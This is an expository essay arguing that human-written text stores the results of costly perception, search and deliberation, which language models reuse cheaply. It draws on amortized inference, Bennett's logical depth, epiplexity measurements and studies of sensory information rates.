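# Human-written text as cached results of costly human cognition

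## The argument and the ideas it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote. Before writing, people have usually looked at something, searched for it, worked it out or asked somebody, and the text mostly records what they concluded. The *amortization picture* is the view that language models are cheap to build, for what they can do, because they reuse this finished work. A model that predicts text well picks up the results of a great deal of human thinking without having to repeat it. A system that had to find out the same things by watching the world, or by acting in it, would cost much more to build.

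### Predicting text, and caching

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next *token* of a text, given the tokens before it. A token is about three quarters of an English word. *From Tokens to States* (2026) describes the model's situation at any moment as a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and its only possible action as choosing one more token to add to the end. The model does this about a hundred times to produce a paragraph. Each choice takes one run of the network from input to output, called a *forward pass*, which has a fixed number of sequential steps.

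In training there is nothing to choose. The network receives real text, and at each position $t$ it gives a probability to the token $x_t$ that in fact came next. The penalty, or *prediction loss*, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\text{loss}_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 for a token that got probability 1 and about 4.6 for a token that got 0.01. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the average penalty over an enormous body of text. Developers then train chatbots further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for good outcomes. The amortization picture applies mainly to the earlier stage.

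A *cached result* is an answer worked out once and stored, so that later uses need only a lookup. Programmers cache results where computing is slow and memory is plentiful. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Cached Thoughts* (2007) applies the idea to the brain. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in half a second can involve only about a hundred sequential steps. A brain this slow should look up as much as it can.

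### Five premises and a doctor's note

The argument runs as follows.

1. Writers infer things from evidence, and the inference costs them time, attention and often equipment.
2. The text they write records the conclusion, and usually little of the work.
3. A language model's loss depends on the probability it gave to the words on the page. How the writer arrived at them does not enter the score.
4. A model can therefore lower its loss by learning a mapping from contexts to conclusions, without carrying out the inference that connects them.
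5. So imitating what people write is cheaper than building a *world model*, an internal representation from which a system can work out what would happen in situations it has not seen described.

A woman comes to a clinic with a swollen, tender calf four days after a long flight. The cause could be a torn muscle, a skin infection, a burst cyst behind the knee, or a clot in a deep vein. The doctor measures both legs, looks for broken skin, asks about injuries and earlier clots, and orders an ultrasound, which shows a vein that does not flatten under pressure. The doctor then types: "Swollen, tender L calf, 4 days after long-haul flight. Diagnosis: deep vein thrombosis."

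That visit took perhaps an hour, on top of years of medical school, and this is the effort premise 1 refers to. The note records the complaint and the diagnosis but leaves out the muscle, the infection, the cyst and the scan (premise 2). Suppose the note is in a model's training data. The model receives the text up to "Diagnosis:" and assigns a probability to what follows. If we treat the diagnosis as a single token for simplicity, a probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. The loss is the same whether the 0.6 came from an understanding of veins or from a tally of old notes (premise 3).

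For premise 4, suppose that 60 in every 100 notes with this opening end in a clot. If we count only two outcomes, "clot" and "something else", a model that always assigns "clot" a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67. A model that assigns it 0.9 averages 0.98, because its loss is high on the other 40 notes. Training thus pushes the model towards the frequency with which doctors wrote down that diagnosis *after doing the examination*. The model can learn this frequency from the notes alone. The alternative in premise 5, a system that starts from the leg itself, would need images, some way of testing the vein, and a working account of how blood flows and clots.

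The example also shows a limit that the premises don't mention. After the scan, the doctor was close to certain, but the model's probability stays at 0.6 because the scan is not in its context. The model can only draw on what it learned about the average outcome of many such examinations.

The premises are not equally secure. The first two are generalizations about people and have plenty of exceptions. A published proof shows much of the work behind it, for example, and a good deal of text records no real inference. Premise 3 follows almost directly from the definition of the loss. Premise 4 is only that a shortcut exists, which leaves open whether training finds it and whether it still suffices once the loss gets very low. Yudkowsky has objected to the whole picture, arguing that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Premise 5 compares costs and depends on whose costs are counted,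 since somebody paid for the examination but the saving goes to whoever builds the model. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, agrees that such models mimic people, and for that reason denies that they model the world.

### Who has argued it

Alex Komoroske's *The pipeline of reasoning that powers society… and LLMs* (May 2024) argues that most reasoning is a fuzzy interpolation between answers that people cached earlier, and that this cache is held in a society's records and habits as well as in individual minds. Occasionally, someone thinks a problem through slowly and deliberately and writes down the result. Others try it, and if it helps them, they copy it or pass it on. Language models are then trained on what survived, and so come to contain what Komoroske calls "cached bits of reasoning". A week earlier, in *LLMs don't reason, they intuit* (2024), he had written that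 people mostly rely on cached reasoning too, because deliberate thought takes a lot of effort.

Komoroske's version includes selection, a step missing from the five premises. If people repeat useful conclusions more often than useless ones, a model that learns frequencies will favor the useful ones without any separate filtering. It is unclear how reliable this selection is, since people also repeat things that are merely catchy.

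The roboticist Sergey Levine has used a similar argument to explain why models of text got ahead of models of video. Two papers from 2025 give it a more formal dress. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues in an appendix that language models mimic the compressed picture of the world that people carry in their heads, and not the world itself. It cites an estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second while the senses take in about a billion. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) treats each sentence $m$ as a sample from a distribution that depends on what everyone in a society has observed ($x$) and done ($a$):

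$$m \sim q\big(m \mid \{\{x^k_t\}, \{a^k_t\}\}_k\big)$$

where $k$ runs over people and $t$ over time. The language model receives only the sentences and learns their overall distribution $p(m)$, with the experience behind them averaged out. Both papers could accept premises 1 to 4. They part company with premise 5, because both hold that the thing learned this way is still a world model, acquired at second hand.

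In *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), the statistician Cosma Shalizi draws on the study of culture to argue that generative AI is mechanized tradition, because much of what people write follows formulas, and formulas are traditions. He borrows a distinction from Jacques Barzun's *The House of Intellect* (1959), in which intelligence is private and dies with its owner, whereas intellect is "intelligence stored up", common property that people can apply "without the effort of redemonstration". Barzun's example is the alphabet, which took a series of intelligent acts to make and then became part of everyone's equipment, so the idea of stored-up thinking depends little on computers.

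### Amortized inference

To amortize a cost is to spread it out. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) used the word for algorithms that do computation in advance so that they can answer a wide range of later queries quickly. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) extended the idea to people. It defines the problem of *amortized inference* as how to reuse inferences flexibly to answer a variety of related queries. A *memoryless* algorithm, by contrast, handles every query independently, so answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. Human vision is plainly not memoryless. In the paper's example, most people struggle to find anything in a picture until they make out a dalmatian, and from then on they recognize it instantly.

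Exact repeats are rare, though, and the interesting case is a stored answer to part of a new question. Gershman and Goodman tested this with a story about bribery in an army. The general defects with probability 0.5. Every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior defects and 0.3 if their superior stays loyal. The first question is how likely a captain is to have defected if two junior officers under him have. The captain's prior probability is 0.5, so Bayes' rule gives $0.49/(0.49+0.09)$, or about 0.84. The second question is how likely the general is to have defected if a second captain has defected too. Answering it from scratch requires a fiddly sum over whether the first captain defected. Reusing the 0.84 leaves two short steps. The juniors' defections alone raise the general's probability of having defected to 0.64, and the second captain's defection raises it to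 0.80.

In the first experiment, 73 people answered the easier kind of question before the harder one, and another 73 answered it afterwards. In the easy-first group, each person's answer to the hard question tended to follow from their own earlier answer, mistakes included (a correlation of 0.28). In the other group the correlation was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A second experiment timed the answers and found a larger speed-up on the hard question, relative to a control question of the same structure, when the easy one came first. The effects are modest and only narrowly pass the usual significance threshold, but they are what reuse predicts, and the control question showed no such correlation.

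In these experiments, the person who does the work of an inference also benefits from it. In the amortization picture, the writer does the work and the model benefits. Gershman and Goodman do not take that step, but DatologyAI (2026) does in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*. The company selects training data, in this case for models that answer questions about images, and describes careful selection as amortizing the "human-rater and prior-model compute already latent in the data". The company acknowledges in a footnote that this is an analogy, because in the strict statistical sense amortized inference means training a network to approximate a probability distribution that is too hard to compute exactly.

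The paper reports that a model with 4 billion active parameters, trained on concise and correct answers, used about 30 tokens per response, while a reasoning model of the same size used 1,284. Their accuracy was similar, at 69.1% and 70.4%, but they got different questions right. The paper concludes that the training had not compressed the longer reasoning into short stored answers, and that reasoning is a separate target for data selection.

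### Direct and amortized optimization

Most later discussion relies on a distinction Beren Millidge drew in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture. *Direct optimization* works out an answer afresh for each problem. A chess program does this when it searches the tree of possible moves from the current position as deep as time allows. *Amortized optimization* uses a collection of solved problems to learn a function that maps a problem directly to a solution. Assembling the collection and fitting the function take a lot of work, but after that a new problem takes one forward pass.

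Millidge took his formulas from Bayesian statistics, where the task is to find parameters $\theta$ that explain a data point $x$:

$$\theta^*_{\text{direct}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathrm{KL}\big[q(\theta; x)\,\|\,p(x,\theta)\big]$$

$$\theta^*_{\text{amortized}} = \arg\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{p(\mathcal{D})}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta^*, f_\phi(x))\big]$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $q$ is the approximation that the optimizer adjusts to fit the model $p$. In the second line, $f_\phi$ is a network with weights $\phi$, $\mathcal{D}$ is a dataset of pairs $(x_i, \theta^*_i)$, and $\mathcal{L}$ penalizes differences between the network's output and the stored solution.

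A reader objected to both lines in the comments. The direct formula compares a distribution over $\theta$ alone with a joint distribution over $x$ and $\theta$. It should use the conditional distribution, and minimize over whatever parameters $\psi$ describe the approximation: $\mathrm{KL}[q_\psi(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid x)]$. In the amortized formula the minimization produces weights $\phi$, yet the left-hand side calls the result $\theta^*$. The reader is right on both counts, though the slip in the direct formula does little harm. The joint distribution is the conditional one multiplied by $p(x)$, which does not depend on $\theta$, so the same approximation wins either way. The more useful complaint was that the distinction has no need of Bayesian statistics. The reader proposed this instead, with $g$ for the system and $A$ for the set of answers it can consider:

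$$\text{direct:}\quad g(x) = \arg\min_{y \in A} L(y)$$

$$\text{amortized:}\quad g(x) = f_{\hat\phi}(x), \qquad \hat\phi = \arg\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[L(y, f_\phi(x))\big]$$

$L$ measures different things in the two lines. In the direct line it measures how good an answer is, and in the amortized line it measures how close the network's answer is to the recorded one. For the doctor, the direct $L$ measures how well a diagnosis fits the patient, and the scan helps to compute it. For the language model, $x$ is the opening of the note, $y$ is the diagnosis and $\mathcal{D}$ is the archive of notes, so training compares the model's output with the recorded diagnosis and never checks either against the patient's leg.

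Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, distinguishes two ways to amortize. One fits a network to stored solutions, and the other scores the network's guesses directly with the objective and uses no stored solutions, so amortization doesn't have to rely on other people's work. The amortization picture of text needs the first method, which in robotics is called behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning. This method avoids evaluating the objective during training, but it requires solutions that somebody has already found, and text is full of them. To show the time saved once a network is trained, Amos gives an example from image modelling in which the network handled a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

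Millidge notes that, given unlimited computing power, direct optimization reaches the best answer, while amortized optimization reaches the best description of the answers in its data. Real systems often mix the two methods. AlphaGo, the Go program, used a trained network to suggest promising moves and a search to choose among them. A later distillation of the post, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, describes the distinction as a spectrum.

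Several commenters argued that a function learned from solutions might itself contain a search, if searching is the best way to match those solutions. Millidge grants that this could happen but thinks the fixed length of a forward pass makes it difficult, although tokens written in one pass feed into the next, so a model can work in stages. The term "amortized" therefore describes how a model was trained and doesn't specify what the network does when it runs.

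### Three meanings of reuse

The mapping in premise 4 could therefore be any of three things, and people who say that language models reuse human thought do not always mean the same one.

The plainest is **retrieval**, in which the model stores a sentence and reproduces it when the context matches, as a software cache does. Such a model would complete the calf note if it had met that note or a near copy, but it could not help with a patient who had an unfamiliar mix of symptoms. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of a language model to a blurry JPEG of the web, where a search for an exact quotation fails because the exact words are not stored. That is too strong as a general rule, because researchers have extracted passages of training text from language models verbatim. The paper itself takes the more careful position that lookup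 tables matter in many kinds of complex systems, including brains, but that language models do not *always* work by lookup.

The amortized formula describes a **fitted function**. The network stores weights that turn features of a context into probabilities, rather than any particular note. It can give a sensible figure for a combination of age, symptom and travel that no doctor recorded, provided the combination is close enough to ones that doctors did record. Rohit Krishnan gives the sceptic's account of this in *Epicycles All The Way Down*. Many different programs can produce the same pattern, so a model that reproduces the pattern may still have missed the process that generated it. His title refers to the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to match the motions of the planets, which produced good tables even though the mechanism was wrong.

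Or the model may have **copied the procedure** and learned, like the doctor, to list the causes of a swollen calf and rule them out one at a time. It could have learned these steps from textbooks and case reports. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) finds that language models have absorbed patterns of human abductive reasoning, or inference to the best explanation of the evidence, as people express it in writing. It also argues that they reproduce the phrasing and structure of explanations without understanding what an explanation is. If so, an apparent copied procedure could be a fitted function that outputs sentences about reasoning. One way to tell the two apart is to change a finding halfway through and see whether the conclusion changes as it should.

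Engineers now deliberately build procedural caches, which store methods instead of answers. In *CPU-ARC* (2026), one model reads transcripts of reasoning by a compute-intensive model and identifies which parts of the input could vary without importantly changing the reasoning. It then writes the steps as small reusable functions for a model that uses less compute to run. A system can also store part of a computation. *Iterative Amortized Inference* counts good starting points and learned update steps, as well as finished mappings, among the things a system can amortize.

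Retrieval and fitted functions let a model skip an inference, whereas a copied procedure only saves it from having to invent one. The model still has to run the steps each time, either inside the network or in tokens on the page. Because a model that works this way does carry out the inference, it hasn't taken the shortcut in premise 4, though that shortcut may still exist. Premise 5 could still hold, since learning a diagnostic method from people who wrote it down may take far less work than discovering it from many cases of swollen legs.

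## Measuring the work a text saves its reader

Whether learning a method from books takes less effort than discovering it depends on how much work went into the books, and standard measures of information don't measure that work. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, illustrated this in *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988) with an ephemeris, a table listing the daily positions of the moon and planets.

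Suppose the table covers a hundred years. It gives two angles, to six digits each, for the moon and seven planets on each of 36,525 days, or about 3.5 million digits. To produce it, an astronomer needs the law of gravitation, a routine for applying it step by step through time, and 70 starting numbers: a mass, three coordinates of position and three of velocity for each of ten bodies, counting the sun and the Earth. All of that fits on a few pages. If the routine advances an hour at a time and uses about 20 arithmetic operations for each pair of bodies, computing the century takes about 800 million operations. A person doing one every ten seconds without a break would need about 250 years.

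Claude Shannon's theory of information, from 1948, measures an outcome by how improbable it was, with the same negative logarithm as the prediction loss. A reader who knows the equations and the starting numbers, and who has unlimited time to calculate, can give every entry in the table a probability of 1. For that reader the table contains no information at all. Kolmogorov complexity does without probabilities and leads to much the same place. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs a string $x$ and then stops, written $K(x)$. For any procedure $f$,

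$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

where $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $x$. If $x$ is the list of starting numbers and $f$ is the routine, the table can hold no more information than those few pages. A table of the same size that somebody filled in by rolling dice has no description much shorter than itself, so it holds 3.5 million digits of information, and no navigator would want it.

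Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, therefore treats this quantity as a measure of randomness. The information in a meaningful object mostly reflects details that its meaning or function did not determine. In a genome, these include evolutionary accidents that could just as well have gone another way. In the ephemeris, they are largely the planets' positions on the first day.

In the 1988 paper, Bennett places the value of a message in its "buried redundancy", the parts that the receiver could have worked out unaided, but only with considerable effort. The value of a message is then the amount of work that its sender plausibly did and its receiver doesn't have to repeat. In the amortization picture, the same is true when the receiver is a neural network.

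### Logical depth

Bennett (2013), in *Computation and Civilization*, quantifies this idea by starting from the preference in science for the most economical hypothesis that fits the facts. The shortest program that outputs $x$ is the most economical account of where $x$ came from, so the program's running time measures the work that plausibly went into $x$. He calls this running time the *logical depth* of $x$.

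The shortest program makes a fragile yardstick by itself, because another program a few bits longer might run a million times faster. Bennett's blog post *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) gives a sturdier definition with two parameters. An object $x$ is *d-deep with s bits significance* if every program $p$ that makes a universal computer $U$ output $x$ in fewer than $d$ steps is compressible by at least $s$ bits:

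$$U(p) = x \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{time}(p) < d \quad \Longrightarrow \quad K(p) \le |p| - s$$

Any fast way to produce $x$ includes at least $s$ bits that a better explanation would make unnecessary.

The quickest program for the ephemeris contains the finished table and prints it. That program is about 11.6 million bits long, but the digits obey the law of gravitation, so a program that computes them from the equations needs only a few pages. Storing every other day and interpolating would halve the length of the printing program and add little running time, but the program would still contain millions of bits that the equations could supply. The table is deep to the extent that every shortcut has to include parts of the answer. If astronomers found a formula as short as the equations and much faster to evaluate, the table would turn out to be shallower than anyone had thought.

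Bennett also explains the significance statistically, by imagining a monkey that types random bits into a computer. Sometimes the monkey types a program that outputs $x$. If $x$ is deep with 20 bits of confidence, fewer than one in $2^{20}$ of these programs, or about one in a million, finish in less time than the depth of $x$. A quick origin for $x$ is then less believable than 20 tails in a row from a fair coin.

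Random strings and trivial strings are both shallow. A string of coin tosses is more or less its own shortest description, and a computer can print it immediately. A string of zeros has a very short description, a loop that prints "0", which also runs fast. A string that alternates zeros with random bits is shallow too, since it is just as easy to print once the random bits are given. Bennett's candidate for something deeper is the second million digits of π, though he had no proof that they are deep. They look random, but a short, slow program can produce them by working through the first million. The ephemeris is close to the string of zeros in information content and far from the dice table, but it is deeper than both.

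Under Bennett's *slow growth law*, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. He illustrates this with a flask of sterile broth, which soon becomes a thriving culture if it contains a single bacterium but otherwise almost certainly stays sterile. The first bacterium already has nearly all the depth of the culture that grows from it. Similarly, a printer can produce ten thousand copies of the ephemeris in a day, but together they are about as deep as one copy. Padding the table with zeros also changes its depth little, and misprints mainly reduce the significance.

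The slow growth law implies that if a language model reliably writes deep text in a few forward passes, the depth must already have been in its weights or context, because a forward pass is a short computation. Depth in the weights could have come from the training text, or training could have produced it, since training is itself an enormous computation. The law is compatible with both. It is also loose, because it holds only up to a polynomial in the computing time, and running times on different universal computers can differ by that much.

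### What a useful text would have to be

The work a text saves depends on what the reader already has. Absolute depth doesn't depend on this, so Bennett's *relative depth* is the notion that fits saved work. By his definition, $y$ is deep relative to $x$ if all the near-shortest programs that compute $y$ from $x$ are slow. The ephemeris is deep relative to the equations and starting numbers, but shallow relative to another copy of the ephemeris. The dates of possible eclipses are shallow relative to the ephemeris, because a reader can find them by scanning it for days when the sun, the Earth and the moon line up. Relative to the equations, the dates are about as deep as the ephemeris.

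Relative depth also allows two strings to be shallow separately but deep together. Let $x$ be a deep string and $r$ a random string of the same length, and let $y$ record the positions where they differ. Both $r$ and $y$ look like coin tosses on their own, so each is shallow. The depth is in the correlation between them, so a reader with both can recover $x$ at once, while a reader with only one learns nothing about $x$.

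Bennett calls an object *cryptic* if it is computationally hard to get from the object to a near-shortest program for it. The ephemeris may be somewhat cryptic. Johannes Kepler spent years on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars before he arrived at an ellipse, and the law of gravitation came decades later, although this history falls well short of a proof. Somebody who wants to know where Mars will be next Tuesday doesn't need the law. Similarly, a model in training can lower its loss on the table by interpolating between rows. How cryptic the table is affects only how much computation it takes to find the rule.

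The equations and starting numbers belong to another class, which *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* calls *ambitious*. A computer given an ambitious object runs a long computation that eventually ends, but the object contains no evidence that anyone has ever done that computation. Textbook exercises printed without their answers are an example.

A recent theory of communication favours messages of roughly this kind. IBM Research's *What happens when information theory accounts for reasoning?* describes logical semantic entropy, a measure for communication in which the receiver can make deductions, so the sender can leave out whatever follows from the rest of the message. The article's example is the sentence Richard Feynman chose to pass on to survivors of a catastrophe, that all things are made of atoms, which is valuable for everything later scientists could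 infer from it. This approach reduces what is sent but leaves the receiver to do the inferring. By the same logic, a sender would transmit the equations and leave out the table, which is sensible if sending takes many resources and calculating takes few. The amortization picture instead assumes that text is plentiful and that working things out takes a lot of effort.

Bennett's last class, *wise* objects, matters most here. An object is wise if it is deep and a large, interesting family of other deep objects is shallow relative to it. His example is the halting set, an infinite list that records which programs eventually stop. No computer can produce the whole list, but anyone who had it could look up the answers to many hard questions.

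Gregory Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a program typed at random will stop, contains the same information in far less space. Its first $n$ digits are enough to determine whether each program up to $n$ bits long stops, which would take about $2^n$ entries in the list. But to extract an answer, the reader has to run all programs side by side until enough of them have stopped. This takes so long that Ω is nearly useless, so packing answers as tightly as possible can destroy their value to the reader. Ω is also shallow, because its digits are algorithmically random.

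A useful body of text therefore has to be deep relative to what its reader already has, in a form the reader has the resources to use. It also has to be wise, because people rarely ask exactly the question that a text answers. The ephemeris is slightly wise. A short search through it gives the phases of the moon and the best nights for viewing Saturn, but it doesn't cover comets or anything beyond its hundred years. Premise 4 of the amortization picture requires a large corpus to be much wiser, so that a reader can answer questions nobody wrote down with little work beyond finding the relevant written answers.

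Nobody can test this by calculating the depth of the corpus. Depth is uncomputable in general, for the same reason that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will stop. With exponential effort, one can prove that a string is deep but not that it is shallow, because a string that looks like noise might be the output of a short program that nobody has run long enough to see finish. The definition is also robust only for strings longer than the few thousand bits needed to program one simple computer to imitate another. For a single medical note, depth is at best a way of thinking about the text, not a measurement of it.

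### Epiplexity

Depth describes an object and an ideal computer with no deadline. A learner has a budget, and an ephemeris that a supercomputer could reduce to a few equations might look like noise to a small network. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build the budget into the definition. Let $T$ be a limit on computing time, and let $P$ range over programs that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within that limit. The best program minimizes its own length plus the expected number of bits needed to write down the data with its help:

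$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \big\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)] \,\big\}$$

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$$

$S_T$ is the *epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity, and measures the structure that a learner with this budget can extract. $H_T$ is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to that learner.

A learner with a large compute budget can describe the ephemeris with a short program that leaves almost no remainder. A learner that can't perform 800 million operations would need something else, perhaps the period of each planet, the size of its backward loops and a long list of corrections. That program is longer and leaves more error, so epiplexity and entropy both rise. A learner with a tiny budget can find little structure in the table, so nearly all of it counts as entropy. The table's epiplexity can therefore be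 highest for a learner with a moderate budget, which ends up with something like the epicycles in Krishnan's title.

The output of a cryptographic random number generator is at the other extreme. The generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string, so the string's Shannon entropy is only the length of the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that the string has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time. Hashes are a familiar example of text that looks random in this way.

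Since nobody can search through all programs, the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. In the simpler method, a network sees each piece of data $Z_i$ once. Its loss on that piece at the time is compared with the loss of the finished network, and the differences are added up:

$$|P_{\text{preq}}| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \big( \log 1/P_i(Z_i) - \log 1/P_M(Z_i) \big)$$

On a graph, the estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss fell in a straight line from 3 bits per token to 1 over a million tokens, the estimate would be a million bits. A slow, sustained decline gives a large area. The area is small for a table of zeros, because the loss collapses at once, and for a table of dice rolls, because the loss never falls.

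The method isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, which needn't yield an upper bound, and it doesn't guarantee that the implied program runs within the time limit. A stricter method trains a student network on samples from a teacher and counts the bits needed to specify each sample to someone who already has the student. This takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simpler method's estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets the same way.

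### Information from computation

By the inequality for $K(f(x))$, calculating the ephemeris adds no information to the equations, but it can add a great deal for a bounded learner. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Each of the 256 possible rules can be specified in 8 bits. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

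Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern that the models learned quickly, so epiplexity and entropy were both low. The models made no progress on rule 30, which gave it maximal entropy and no epiplexity. On rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly throughout training, so epiplexity was high. The three programs are almost identical in length and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 produced much learnable structure.

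A further experiment with rule 54 compared two kinds of model, which resemble the two ways of handling the ephemeris. One had to predict the final row directly, while the other could write out the intermediate rows. With little compute, the direct model did better, and as its compute grew it learned more structure, probably regularities in the moving shapes the rule produces and in how they collide. Past a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply, presumably because that model had found the short rule and now had enough compute to apply it. The researchers expect such drops to be rare with natural data, where more compute should usually reveal more structure.

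### Text against images

To compare natural data, the same team trained models of up to 160 million parameters on web text, chess games and small images, using at most $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three. Web text had the most epiplexity. The images had the least, though they had the most information overall. More than 99% of the information in the images, such as exact pixel values, counted as random. The researchers then used published scaling laws to extrapolate to a trillion tokens and $10^{25}$ operations, roughly the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and language again had the most epiplexity.

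The scaling laws also indicate how structure accumulates. If the part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens $D$ falls as $(D_0/D)^{\beta}$, the area under the curve works out, for a large $D$, as

$$S \approx \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, D_0^{\beta}\, D^{\,1-\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at about 0.28, a typical value for text, ten times as much text yields about five times as much structure.

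This comparison gives some support to the amortization picture, in which writers discard the pixels and keep what they concluded from them, but less than it seems to. The result depends partly on encoding, since converting images into coarser units before training raised their epiplexity significantly. More importantly, epiplexity measures what a learner takes in, not how much work went into producing the data. Rule 54 generates data with plenty of epiplexity in 48 passes over a row of cells. An ephemeris encrypted with a strong cipher would represent as much astronomical labour as the plain version but have almost no epiplexity. The amortization picture requires text to be both laborious to produce and learnable with limited compute, and these experiments measured only the second.

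Finzi and colleagues thought the structure should also be useful on other tasks, but Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe that hypothesis as largely untested. They trained a separate 124-million-parameter model on each of five kinds of text, including computer code, biomedical papers and Wikipedia, and gave all five models the same seven tests. Average scores rose with the epiplexity of the training text (a correlation of 0.88), though with only five data points this is barely statistically significant. They then chose training data by its expected gain in epiplexity. At 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy was 43.3% with this method, compared with 42.8% with the best earlier method and 42.2% with no selection.

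*PRECOCIAL* (2026) found a similar pattern when small networks trained on data from computer programs before training on real text. The networks tended to predict the text better when the programs had higher epiplexity (a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and perplexity, a measure of prediction error). The entropy estimate had no such relationship. But epiplexity distinguished broad families of programs better than it ranked similar programs. In two of three automated searches, the final program gave better results than a program from an earlier round that had higher epiplexity.

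### Wrong tables

Neither logical depth nor epiplexity depends on whether a text is correct. Logical depth depends on how long the computation behind it must have been, and epiplexity on how much of the result a learner can absorb. An astronomer who enters the wrong mass for Jupiter will do 800 million operations and get a table of planetary positions that is wrong throughout, yet the table will be about as deep as the correct one, and a network would find about as much structure in it.

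Bennett considered using depth to measure what is worth preserving, since it assigns value to books, species and cultures that would be hard to replace. But he noted that a nuclear weapon is complex and not good, and suggested averaging over the consequences, which requires a standard other than depth. Finzi and colleagues also stress that a model can extract a lot of structure that is irrelevant to its task. Somebody has to compare tables with the sky to separate the true ones from the false ones, or enough navigators have to stop buying the almanac that misleads them. The second is the selection Komoroske relies on.

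## What writers have already done: perception, search and deliberation

Most text comes from some mixture of perception, search and deliberation. To make an almanac, people observed the sky (perception), tried theories until one fitted (search), and worked through the arithmetic (deliberation). A weather diary comes almost entirely from perception, a recipe mostly from search, and a legal opinion mostly from deliberation. Text preserves the results of some of these kinds of work much better than others, although the first premise of the amortization picture treats all three alike.

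### Perception

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that the senses take in about a billion bits per second while behaviour carries about ten. The larger figure is based on the eye, which has 6 million cones (light-sensitive cells) that can each transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion in total. The smaller figure is based on tasks with a clear standard of success. An advanced typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces 10 bits per second. A champion at memorizing shuffled packs of cards takes in about 18 bits per second, and the record holder for memorizing binary digits about 5. Some of the rates listed in the paper are higher (39 for speech, up to 45 for reading), but the eye's rate is still tens of millions of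 times greater.

The two numbers measure different things. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the behavioural rate counts only what changes the outcome of the task, such as which key someone hits, but not how hard they hit it. The sensory rate is a capacity, and much of what the cones transmit is redundant, so the retina's circuits can shrink the signal at least tenfold before it leaves the eye.

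The ratio also does not measure the work of choosing what to keep. A device that kept one bit in a hundred million at random would have the same ratio, but its output would be useless. A doctor who looks at a swollen calf for ten seconds could receive 16 billion bits through each eye. The note "Swollen, tender L calf" has 22 characters, so it carries about 22 bits at the one bit per character used for the typist. To write it, the doctor had to know which details were medically relevant.

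One such phrase preserves almost nothing of the scene, but millions of them together preserve a surprising amount. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They asked three GPT models to rate how similar two colours are, given only the six-character codes that web designers use for them. They also asked for similarity ratings for pitch, loudness, spoken consonants, taste and the timbre of instruments, and compared all the ratings with people's judgments. The best model in each case had a correlation of 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and for colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. The low figures are partly due to inconsistency in the human judgments. Two halves of the human group agreed with each other at only 0.46 on consonants, so the best model did about as well there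 as anyone could expect.

When the researchers placed similar colours close together, the result was the colour wheel. The tones formed a spiral in which notes an octave apart lay close together, even though one has twice the frequency of the other.

Some of this structure was already in the questions. A colour code is three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a model could recover part of the colour wheel by comparing them, without knowing how colours look. The octave is harder to explain this way, because nothing in the arithmetic makes a doubled frequency sound like the same note. People heard the similarity and wrote about it. When asked to explain its ratings, GPT-4 referred to octaves and harmonic relations, which are terms from music theory. GPT-4 was also trained on images, but its advantage over the other models was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste, so the images probably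 contributed little.

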